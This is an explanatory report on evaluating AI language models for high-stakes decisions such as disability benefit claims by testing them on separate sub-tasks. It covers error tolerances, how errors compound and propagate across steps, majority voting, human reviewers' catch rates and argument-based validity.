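# Assessing AI for high-stakes decisions by testing it on separate sub-tasks

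## What it means to test an AI system one sub-task at a time

Decisions about whether to grant asylum, whether to pay a disability benefit or which treatment to recommend can change a person's life. Much of the work behind them is reading and writing documents. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, can now do much of that reading and writing. An organisation that wants to use one needs a way to find out whether it is good enough.

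Testing the system on the decision itself is difficult. In *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a set of slides for the Colorado legislature, Venkatasubramanian (2025) explains why by comparing general-purpose AI with older software. An older system might predict whether a child would be in foster care two years after a first report of concern, and anyone could later count how many children were. A general-purpose language model comes with no such prediction target. Venkatasubramanian calls decisions high-stakes when they affect people's lives, opportunities or access to services. He would allow general-purpose AI in such decisions only if somebody can evaluate it for the specific task, reliably and with a clear understanding of the inputs.

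An organisation can test an AI on specific tasks by splitting the work behind a decision into pieces, testing the AI on each piece separately, and leaving a person to put the pieces together and decide. Each piece is a *sub-task*, with a defined input, a defined output and some way to tell whether the output is good. Splitting the work is called *decomposition*, and putting the pieces back together is called *recombination*. A *sub-task test* scores the AI on one sub-task in isolation, while an *end-to-end test* scores the final decision, including any human contribution to it.

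### One benefit claim, five sub-tasks

In an invented case, a 52-year-old warehouse worker with rheumatoid arthritis claims a disability benefit. Her 180-page file consists of the claim form, her family doctor's notes, two hospital letters and a physiotherapist's report. The benefit, also invented, goes to people who have been unable to wash, dress or cook without help on most days for at least three months. An officer has to decide whether she gets it.

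The office begins by mapping the workflow, writing down what officers actually do with such a file. They extract facts from the medical records, find the applicable rules, list contradictions, build a timeline, draft a summary and then decide. A real map would probably include more. An experienced officer might ring the claimant, or know that one local clinic never records anything about washing and dressing. *Coverage* is how much of what determines the decision the tested sub-tasks include. If the map omits something, no later test will cover it.

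The next step is to set the boundaries between sub-tasks, ideally wherever there is an output that somebody could check without redoing all the work before it. Every boundary also creates a *hand-off*, the point where one sub-task's output becomes the input of another or reaches the person who decides. If the extraction drops the month in which the claimant stopped being able to dress herself, the timeline will also lack that month, which the three-month rule depends on.

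Each sub-task then needs a *reference answer* to score the output against. It can be a known fact or the judgment of experts.

| Sub-task | A correct output | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from the medical records | Every diagnosis, treatment and statement about what she can do, with date and page, and nothing the records do not contain | A trained clerk with the file open, plus a nurse for clinical terms |
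| Find the applicable rules | Every provision that bears on the claim, in the version in force on the claim date | A benefits lawyer or senior officer |
| List contradictions | Every pair of statements that disagree about the same ability, event or date, with both pages | Two experienced officers reading separately, and a third where they differ |
| Build a timeline | The right events in the right order, with gaps shown as gaps | A clerk, against the dated documents |
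| Draft a summary | Every point an officer would need, for and against the claim, without slant or invention | A panel of officers, against a list of required points agreed beforehand |

Sub-tasks lower in the table have less definite reference answers, and even contradictions are less clear-cut than they look. Suppose the physiotherapist writes in March that the claimant dresses unaided, and a hospital letter in April says her husband dresses her most mornings. One of the statements may be wrong, or the illness may have flared up. The AI only has to put the two statements side by side; the officer has to work out what they mean. The summary needs the most care because the officer may read it first. It could easily have what lawyers call *material influence*, an effect on the substance of the decision and therefore on its outcome.

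*Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, describes a test of nearly this design in legal work. Law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions with reference answers, and Vals AI tested four AI products, each on four to six of the study's seven sub-tasks, which included data extraction, summarisation and building chronologies. A control group of lawyers answered the same questions, believing them to be ordinary client work. Vals AI broke each reference answer into separate "checks", and a language model marked each one as a pass or a fail. The scores are too old to be much use in judging current products, but two findings matter for the design. First, the tools tended to stop at the first relevant clause. When a question called for three passages on warranty disclaimers, every tool found at least one but none found all three. Second, the lawyers met only 50.3% of the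 checks on summaries, against reference answers that other lawyers had written. An office that required an AI system to score 95% on summaries without first scoring its own officers might be setting a standard that none of them could meet.

### Setting a tolerance and testing against it

The *error tolerance* is the highest rate of wrong outputs that the organisation will accept. It can vary. If the AI misses a contradiction, the claimant could lose her benefit, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the officer's time, so it makes sense to set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

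Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set out a way to test whether a system meets its tolerance. Their setting is somewhat different (they want to know which answers an organisation can release with no human review at all), but the statistics carry over. Experts mark a pilot batch of outputs by the standard they apply to their own work. The organisation then asks how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were right at the limit. With a limit of 5%, which Cho and Sun use for questions about financial reports, and with B errors among R marked outputs, that probability is

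P(Bin(R, 0.05) ≤ B),

where Bin is the binomial distribution, the standard formula for the number of errors in R independent tries. The system passes if the probability is small, say below 5%. With no errors at all the formula reduces to 0.95 to the power R, which first drops below 5% at R = 59. A single error raises the requirement to 93 outputs. Five errors in 100 may look like meeting a 5% limit, but the probability is then about 62%, so the result is no evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

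Testing five sub-tasks also gives the AI five chances to pass by luck. Cho and Sun correct for repeated testing with a refined procedure. A cruder correction divides the permitted risk by five, so each sub-task has to pass at 1%, which takes 90 outputs without an error. Cho and Sun's guarantee also assumes that the system stays the same between the pilot and daily use, so the office has to test again if the supplier updates the model.

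The test can run on closed files, where a mistake hurts nobody. In a pure sub-task test, the AI always gets correct input, so the timeline test starts from a list of facts that a person has checked. This makes the score easy to interpret, but probably a bit higher than it would be in daily use, when the timeline will start from whatever the AI extracted.

Passing a sub-task test does not settle how much freedom the AI should have. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a management framework that has not yet had a field trial. Before handing over a task, a team asks how well defined it is, how easily the output can be checked, how serious an error would be, and how well this AI has done on this type of task so far. Where errors would be very serious, Bara never accepts sampling alone as a check on outputs, however good the AI's record. The framework also excludes AI entirely from work that is ill-defined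 or hard to check. It would allow an AI to extract dates from hospital letters, but probably not to decide whether a woman who can dress herself on good days "cannot dress without help on most days".

The last step is to assign the recombination to a named person, in this case the officer. Bara wants a named human owner for every AI output, arguing that nobody has enough reason to keep checking properly if responsibility rests with a process. The officer could apply a formula fixed in advance, such as points for each activity the claimant cannot manage (*combination by rule*), but in this example she uses her overall judgment. The typical risk for her is *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI output that she would have rejected if she had checked it. Bara suggests planting known errors among the outputs to see how many the reviewers catch.

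### Splitting the work or only the marking scheme

Some tests grade an AI system's work in parts but have it do the whole task, so they don't test sub-tasks separately. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) published by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In each of its roughly 1,250 tasks, an AI agent, meaning a model that works through many steps by itself and can open and write files, does a whole assignment, such as a memo on the risks in a company takeover. The work is graded against separate pass/fail criteria, 57 for the takeover memo and over 75,000 across all tasks. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

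A system's score depends greatly on whether one counts the criteria it met or the tasks it fully passed. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) results of 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and fully passed 27.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and fully passed 16.3% of the tasks.

The 96.3% is a score for whole tasks, not sub-tasks. The model had to carry its own findings from one step to the next and combine them itself, so the figure already includes the effect of any mistakes along the way. But a failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent never opened the contract, misread it, or lost the point while writing the memo. For the benefit claim, splitting the marking scheme would mean checking one finished recommendation from the AI against a long checklist, whereas splitting the work means checking five outputs, each with its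 own test, and leaving the decision to an officer.

### The case for testing the pieces

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) is an early statement of the argument. Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, was mainly discussing how to train AI, but the reasoning applies to testing too. For decisions with distant consequences, gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". People nevertheless trust plenty of things they have never seen succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought's proposal was to reduce long tasks to short ones that each make sense independently, and to judge those. (The telescope's engineers also knew how the modules fitted together, which is a lot to ask of a benefit decision.)

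Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit for adults, shows how scarce outcome data can be. According to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a bulletin from the Department for Work and Pensions, tribunals overturned only 3% of the initial decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. In April to June 2026, tribunals overturned the decision in 67% of the PIP cases they cleared at a hearing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Together, these figures suggest that about one initial decision in twenty gets a verdict at a hearing, though this estimate is rough because the periods differ. Claimants chose which cases to fight, so the 67% is not an estimate of how often officers make wrong decisions in general. Verdicts are also slow, as tribunals took an average of 37 weeks to dispose of a social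 security case.

Even a panel of experts may not supply a reference answer for the whole decision. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. The experts rated how well each person functioned, then judged, as Polish disability boards must, whether the person needed constant or long-term care or assistance. Neither the experts' ratings nor those of seven AI models were significantly associated with their judgments. A weak association could have gone undetected with 35 experts, but a bigger sample would not fix some of the problem, which lay in the concepts. Polish regulations refer to "basic life needs", which the physicians and the models took to mean mostly survival and self-care, leaving out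 the communicative and social needs that the psychologists included.

It is much easier to check whether page 41 dates a diagnosis to 3 May, and a clerk can do it the same afternoon. Checking many outputs can still take a long time. Vals AI estimated that marking all the outputs in its legal study by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours.

Sub-task tests also show where a failure occurred. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought described an early procedure for this in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). They wanted a language model to report which placebo a medical trial had used. They split the job into finding the relevant section of the paper and reading the answer out of it, then scored the results against known answers. When an answer was wrong, they checked each step's inputs and outputs to see whether the model had found the wrong section or misread the right one, then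 fixed the step that had failed. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 25% to 65%. Those percentages came from the weak models of the time, but software developers still work this way. *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025), a practitioner's guide from hamel.dev, recommends sorting errors by the stage at which they arise, as well as measuring the final result.

### Three claims that need three different tests

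The main worry is that an AI can pass the test for every sub-task while the decisions get worse. This can happen because the split left out whatever made the decision hard, or because small errors pass unnoticed from one sub-task to the next and add up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that ran into the first problem. Some AI-made splits of logic puzzles had sub-tasks for translating each statement into formal logic but none for solving the puzzle.

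A sub-task test directly measures only how well the AI does the sub-task. Good scores can lead people to assume also that the person combines the outputs well and that the resulting decisions are at least as good as before. If the AI extracts facts correctly from 95% of closed files, the office has learned something about how well it extracts facts from similar files, but nothing yet about how well its officers use those facts.

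To test how well officers combine the outputs, the office has to hold the outputs fixed. It can give several officers the same five outputs for the same claim, some with planted errors, and see whether they catch the errors, whether they reach the same decision, and whether that decision follows from the findings they say they accept. The Polish experts' ratings and answers are a reason to check the last of these. Machines can also combine correct answers badly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models, on questions where they had answered every sub-question correctly, still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time.

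Bean, Payne and colleagues show in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that an AI can perform much better alone than people do when using it. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three language models, working alone from the full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group that used web searches or any other method they liked did better than they did. Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms when describing the scenario to the model. More occurred because the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. The models' scores on exam-style medical questions did not predict these results. The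 participants were lay people using older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), so the size of the gap probably won't carry over to trained officers with current systems, though the two ways information was lost seem more likely to.

To show that decisions are at least as good as before, evaluators need to test the whole decision process end to end and compare the results with a baseline. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues for comparing them with both people working alone and the AI working alone. Across six clinical study settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. A hospital that compared them only with unassisted clinicians would have seen the improvement but missed that the model did better alone.

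For the benefit office, this would mean drawing closed files at random, having some officers decide with the AI's outputs and others without, and asking a panel to judge the decisions without knowing which ones used the AI. The panel may not agree on the right decision, which is the difficulty that led the office to split the work. The office would also have to pay experts to read whole files, so it might manage only a few hundred. With so few, a modest fall in the quality of decisions could easily go unnoticed.

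## How errors in separate sub-tasks add up

Suppose the AI in the benefit office gets each of its five sub-tasks right on 97% of claims. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one sub-task makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the five chances multiply:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97^5 ≈ 0.859.

So about 86% of claims would reach the officer with all five outputs correct. Raising that to 95% would require each sub-task to be right about 99% of the time.

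*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without error with probability p^t, so its chance of an error-free run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance drops below one half at step 23 with 97% accuracy per step, at step 69 with 99%, and at step 693 with 99.9%. This is a reason to be careful about splitting work very finely. If a system gets a task right 97% of the time, splitting the task into two halves improves the result only if the system gets each half right more than about 98.5% of the time.

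### When errors fall on the same claims

Errors in the five sub-tasks are probably not independent, since a badly scanned hospital letter can spoil both the extraction and the timeline. Without independence, the five accuracies no longer fix the share of error-free claims, but they do limit it. Take 1,000 claims. Each sub-task goes wrong on 30 of them, which makes 150 errors in all. If no two errors ever fall on the same claim, they affect 150 claims and leave 85% clean. If all five sub-tasks fail on the same 30 claims, 97% are clean. In general, with error rates e₁ to e₅,

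1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) ≤ P(all five right) ≤ 1 − (the largest e).

If the errors are independent, they affect 141 claims, which is close to the worst case of 150. So as long as the 97% holds in daily use, an office that multiplies its accuracies is more likely to overstate the number of affected claims than to understate it by much. Clustered errors affect fewer claims, but they fall on the same people. A claimant with a rare illness and handwritten notes might have three wrong outputs in her file while the average accuracy still looks fine.

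### What a reviewer adds

If the officer catches and corrects a share c of the errors before she decides, each error rate e becomes e(1 − c). If she corrects half of them, a 3% error rate falls to 1.5%, and the chance that all five sub-tasks are free of errors is 0.985^5, or about 93%, assuming errors are independent.

| Share of errors caught (c) | Error rate left in each sub-task | Claims with all five outputs right |
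|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 86% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 97% |

To get to 99% she would have to catch about 93% of the errors.

The formula assumes that she never turns a right output into a wrong one and that she properly corrects every error she notices. The second assumption can fail badly. In 2020, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that the department had not ensured an accurate and timely correction for about 82% of the claims that needed one after quality reviews (*The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies*). Those reviews took place after the decision, so an officer with the file still open should do better. But if she notices half the errors and properly fixes 80% of those, c is 0.4 and the 93% falls to 91%.

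The catch rate also depends on how obvious the errors are. Suppose half of the AI's errors are glaring, such as a diagnosis dated 2062, and the officer catches 80% of them. The other half are plausible, such as "March" for "May", and she catches 20% of those, so she catches 50% overall. The supplier then releases an update that removes four in five of the glaring errors and none of the plausible ones. The AI's error rate falls from 3% to 1.8% per sub-task, but the officer's catch rate also falls, from 50% to 30%, even though she works just as carefully. The rate of errors she misses falls from 1.5% to 1.26% per sub-task, so the share of error-free claims rises by only about one percentage point, to 94%.

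Fatigue has a simpler effect. If she catches half the errors in the morning but only a fifth by late afternoon, 89% of the day's last claims are error-free, compared with 93% in the morning. An office that measures c with planted errors, as Bara suggests, should make them plausible and plant some late in the day.

It would help if the AI could point her to its doubtful outputs. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested this in more than 50 language models, on long tasks with exactly one right answer. It measured how reliably a model's confidence was higher for its right items than for its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within a single answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7. Confidence was more informative about whole lines than about single items. Models trained to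 reason at length made fewer errors than otherwise identical models, but their confidence was less useful for identifying the errors that remained.

### From a correct file to a correct decision

Many errors are harmless, so none of these percentages is the share of right decisions. An extracted date that is a month out changes nothing if the claimant has needed help with dressing for two years, but it loses her the benefit if she has needed help for three months and a week. If one error in five would change the decision, each sub-task has a decisive error on only 0.6% of claims, and 97% of claims have no decisive errors even without a reviewer. This average somewhat overstates how well the system does on borderline claims, where decisive errors will be concentrated.

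The officer can still make a wrong decision when all five outputs are right. If 97% of claims have no decisive error, and the officer decides 90% of those correctly but gets every claim with a decisive error wrong, the share of right decisions is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%.

Benefit agencies have long measured the accuracy of decisions separately from the quality of the work behind them. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) set targets of 97% for correct initial disability determinations and 90.6% for files that reviewers do not have to send back for more evidence or a different decision. The second target is lower because that measure also counts faults that could have affected the decision but did not.

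The veterans' department has measured accuracy both by medical condition and by whole claim. In *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of a veteran who claims for five conditions and gets a wrong decision on one. The claim is 80% accurate when measured by condition, but 0% accurate when measured as a whole unless the error does not affect the benefits. GAO (2014) told Congress that the department reported 96% accuracy by condition and 90% by claim for fiscal year 2013. The lowest regional scores were further apart, at 87.0% by condition and 78.4% by claim.

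### How many test cases a rare error needs

An office can check a 5% error limit with about 60 clean outputs. Rarer errors take far more. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

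For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 300 cases, the error rate could still be 1%. To support a claim that the AI errs less than once in 1,000 outputs, the office needs about 3,000 outputs with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. If all five sub-tasks have to meet that limit and the office tests each at the stricter 1% level, it needs about 4,600 error-free outputs per sub-task, and someone has to produce a reference answer for each output.

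The cases also have to be independent of one another. Three thousand facts from 100 files are not 3,000 cases, because one doctor's handwriting can spoil thirty facts at once. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows how much this matters. In that experiment a small language model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger of 400 records and wrote a running count at every step. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. Dividing 3 by 8,000 would put the error rate below 0.04% per step. But errors within a run are not independent, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with failure in as many as 17% of runs. (Serval uses a two-sided interval, which is a little wider than 3/20.)

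The error-free results also held only under the original conditions. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (November 2025) reported the most striking success so far for splitting work into tiny pieces, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

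Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate sub-task. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

For each move the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree with one another, then with a required lead of k votes the right answer wins with probability

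p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each call is right 97% of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, voting cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.003%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical in very long tasks. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps each call covers, because whole sequences of moves rarely match.

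The system also rejected answers as suspect if they were too long or in the wrong format, and asked again. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter answers. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The system made all one million moves correctly, with a few close calls that could have been predicted with the 3/n rule. In a pilot, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times, which suggested that errors were close to independent. By the 3/n rule, that result still allows for up to about 300 moves in the full puzzle that the model would get wrong both times. In the full run, one move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and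 colleagues print for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a pile for the top one and twice chose the same illegal move. Those two answers counted as different candidates only because they described the resulting position differently, which split the votes for the illegal move.

The puzzle is a very favourable case. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and under that strategy each position has exactly one correct next move, which a program can compute. They could therefore easily measure the error rate beforehand and choose the number of votes accordingly. The whole state of the problem fits in three short lists, and two answers either match exactly or don't. They say that their analysis assumes independent errors with the same rate at every step, and that tasks requiring insight would need an extended method. In an early attempt at such a method, the system chose its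 own way of splitting up multiplication problems, which also have a single right answer. It solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the AI reads "manages with prompting" correctly only 40% of the time, and otherwise takes it to mean "manages alone", then by the same formula requiring a three-vote lead cuts its accuracy on such sentences to 23%. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for splitting up problems, makes the same objection to majority voting in general. Models do tend to repeat particular mistakes. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), two small models attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, starting afresh each time, and between 40% and 62% of their wrong answers repeated an earlier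 wrong answer to the same problem. For a benefit office, unanimous votes would be weak evidence that the AI had understood a doctor's phrase.

### Whether one error leads to more

In the million-step experiment, each call to the AI was made without access to earlier mistakes. In ordinary use, an AI's input often includes its own previous outputs, and several experiments have tested whether errors in those outputs cause further errors.

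Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for a running total as the words came in. They changed the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored only the latest addition and not the total it started from. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

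Thinking does not seem to solve this problem in every setting. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the earlier turns of a conversation and then asked the same question again. On problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. All three did worse, even though Gemini was allowed to think. Seeing a wrong answer to the same question encourages copying more than seeing errors on earlier, different questions, so the two results may not conflict. Copying was common in the seven small models tested on multiple-choice questions. After ten planted errors, between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with the third expected from choosing randomly among the wrong options.

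Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier items in a long answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. This could just mean that hard problems produce errors throughout. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, they had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, a task in which each item is independent of the others. They then edited the earlier items and had the models redo a later one. Adding errors to the earlier items made the later one less accurate, and correcting errors made it more accurate, though by a smaller amount.

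An error in one step can also carry over into later steps. Serval added 10 to the running count partway through the ledger, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), which tests chains of Claude agents, an undetected content error affected an average of 0.93 later steps in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. Faults in the agents' tools did not spread.

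Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, and much of it from small or older models. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on more realistic agent tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like one error leading to others, though they call such judgments subjective. The effect is real, but these experiments don't establish how large it would be for a current model reading benefit files.

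If the office tested each sub-task with correct input, the share of claims with no errors stays at about 86% however much early errors cause later ones. A claim is error-free only if each output is right when all the earlier ones were right, which is roughly what those tests measured. But the other 14% of claims will contain more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula, not fitted to data. If every earlier error adds d to the chance of failure at each later step, the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + d)^(t − 1), where q is the rate when there are no earlier errors. With q at 3% and an invented d of 0.3, the fifth sub-task goes wrong on almost 9% of claims, though it failed only 3% of the time in its own test. Claims with errors then contain about two each instead of one.

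Those errors are also harder to catch because they are consistent with each other. If the extraction drops a month, and the timeline and summary lack it too, the officer can't find the mistake by comparing the three documents. She has to go back to the medical records.

Correcting errors early is therefore worthwhile. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept going for longer when they could see only their most recent turns, although this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. In Serval's ledger, a program with access to the true count reminded the model of it before each record, and the model recovered within two steps. In the benefit office, a clerk would instead have to check the extracted facts against the file before the AI built the timeline.

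## What must hold before good results on the sub-tasks count for the decision

The 97% in the office's calculations comes from closed files, but the office wants to rely on it for new claims and eventually for decisions. Medical schools have a similar problem. A student answers questions for a few hours, and a hospital wants to know from her answers whether she can treat patients.

Educational testing has a standard way of dealing with this, called *argument-based validity*, which Kane (2013) sets out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. On this view, only a particular use of a test's scores can be valid, and whoever proposes that use has to state every inference between the scores and the use and find evidence for each.

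### Four inferences from a score to a decision

Kane groups the inferences under four headings. The wording below for the first three roughly follows *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method.

| Inference | What the office has to assume | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark captures whether the output was any good | Clear marking rules and trained markers who agree |
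| Generalisation | The score on the sample reflects all files of that kind | A random sample, large enough |
| Extrapolation | Performance in the test reflects performance in daily work | Realistic test conditions, or a trial on live claims |
| Decision | That level of performance justifies relying on the outputs | A comparison of final decisions with and without the AI |

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked all four inferences for public AI benchmarks, to build a price index for AI services, and found that the scoring inference failed. Six of the nine benchmarks it could test worked differently for models released in different years, which can happen when newer models have seen the questions. An office that tests models on its own confidential files mostly avoids that problem. Its argument is more likely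 to fail at the extrapolation or decision inference, where the evidence often comes from separate studies with gaps between them.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. If the application overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the finished memos are defective, even though both results remain true. Neither result reflects these omissions, because the benchmark didn't require a search and the lawyers counted only invented citations.

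Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation in which two of the leading tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and one of them gave incomplete answers on more than 60%.

Reynolds's remedy is to compare what exactly neighbouring studies tested, on which population of cases, under what conditions, with what outcome measure and over what period. Any mismatch needs its own evidence. For the benefit office, this means that six conditions must hold.

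### The sub-tasks cover what decides the claim

Experienced officers notice when a detail matters, and this skill is easy to leave off a list of sub-tasks. For example, stiffness from rheumatoid arthritis is typically worst in the morning. Suppose that every record of the warehouse worker dressing unaided comes from an afternoon appointment. The AI extracts each statement with its date and page, as specified, but leaves out the time of day because nobody asked for it. An officer reading the file might have noticed the pattern.

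To test coverage, the office can ask two experienced officers to decide a sample of closed claims from the full files and list every detail that swayed them. It then counts how many of those details appear in any of the AI's five outputs. The officers should write their lists before they see any AI output. Reynolds requires the same of lawyers, who list the controlling cases for each request before the application produces a draft, so that what the application finds doesn't influence the standard used to judge it. People can't always say what swayed them, so the count probably overstates coverage somewhat.

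### The test inputs resemble the real ones

The office can measure how much the timeline score depended on correct input by running the timeline sub-task twice on the same claims, once with checked facts and once with the facts the AI extracted.

Testing should also include inputs that are messy in ways that don't change the correct answer. Reynolds proposes inserting similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the application's search results. The benefit office could add letters from an old claim by the same person and check whether events from 2019 appear in the wrong place.

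Averages can hide what goes wrong in such a test. Reynolds reports data from 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. An improvement in one claimant's timeline doesn't help another claimant whose timeline got worse, so the office has to compare the two runs claim by claim.

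### Hand-offs keep the decisive details

According to a hospital letter, the claimant's husband dresses her "most mornings". The AI extracts "needs help with dressing", which is true, and a marker might well pass it. But the benefit rule depends on whether she needs help on most days, and the extract leaves out how often she needs it, so nobody can tell from the timeline or the summary.

The office can check for lost details by writing pairs of test files that differ in only one decisive detail, such as "most mornings" in one and "some mornings" in the other. If the officer would receive the same outputs for both files, the hand-off has lost the detail, even if each output is accurate. To fix this, the office has to work out from the benefit rules which distinctions can change the decision. It can't just pass everything along, because the officer would then be back to reading 180 pages.

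### Serious errors count for more

Suppose the office tries two systems on the same 1,000 claims. System A gets 30 extractions wrong, and two of those errors would each make a claimant lose her benefit. System B gets only 15 wrong, but eight of those errors would. System B is more accurate, at 98.5% to System A's 97%, but it would do four times as much serious harm.

The reference answers therefore need weights. To find out which errors are serious, the office can take closed claims, correct one error at a time, and ask an officer whether the decision would change. It may treat the worst kind of error as an automatic failure instead of weighting it. In Reynolds's design, a single citation in a finished memo that doesn't lead to a source counts as a failure, however many other citations are correct. By the 3/n rule, finding no such citation in 200 memos is still compatible with as many as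 1.5% of memos containing one.

The office should decide how many false alarms are as bad as one wrongly refused benefit before it sees the scores. This is a value judgment that no test can settle, and if the office waits, it will be tempted to pick weights that suit the system it has already bought. Where experts disagree about the reference answer, Reynolds would mark the case as disputed rather than force a consensus, which also keeps the AI from losing marks for agreeing with one of the experts.

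### The officer has the time, the sources and the authority to disagree

Bara points out that an AI can write a twenty-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours. People also tend to scrutinise polished text less. At one minute a page, the warehouse worker's file takes three hours to read. An officer with twenty minutes per claim can check a few page references at most, and only if the outputs include them and she can open the file. She also has to be free to disagree, and the office makes agreeing easier if it requires a written justification only when she departs from the AI's summary.

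The records will partly show whether the officer is checking the AI's outputs. If the AI is 97% accurate on each sub-task, at least 15 of every 500 claims contain a wrong output, so an officer who has corrected only three is probably not checking. A better test is to plant errors during a normal working week and score the same outputs before and after her review, recording what she changed and how long it took.

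Because the catch rate depends on how obvious the errors are, it belongs to the system whose errors she was checking. Reynolds puts this as a formula. For a given system, the chance of a fault in the finished work is

P(final fault | system) = Σ P(final fault | draft, system) × P(draft | system),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. An evaluator often knows only P(final fault | draft), averaged over several systems, and uses that instead. The substitution is safe if reviewers catch a given draft fault equally well whichever system produced it.

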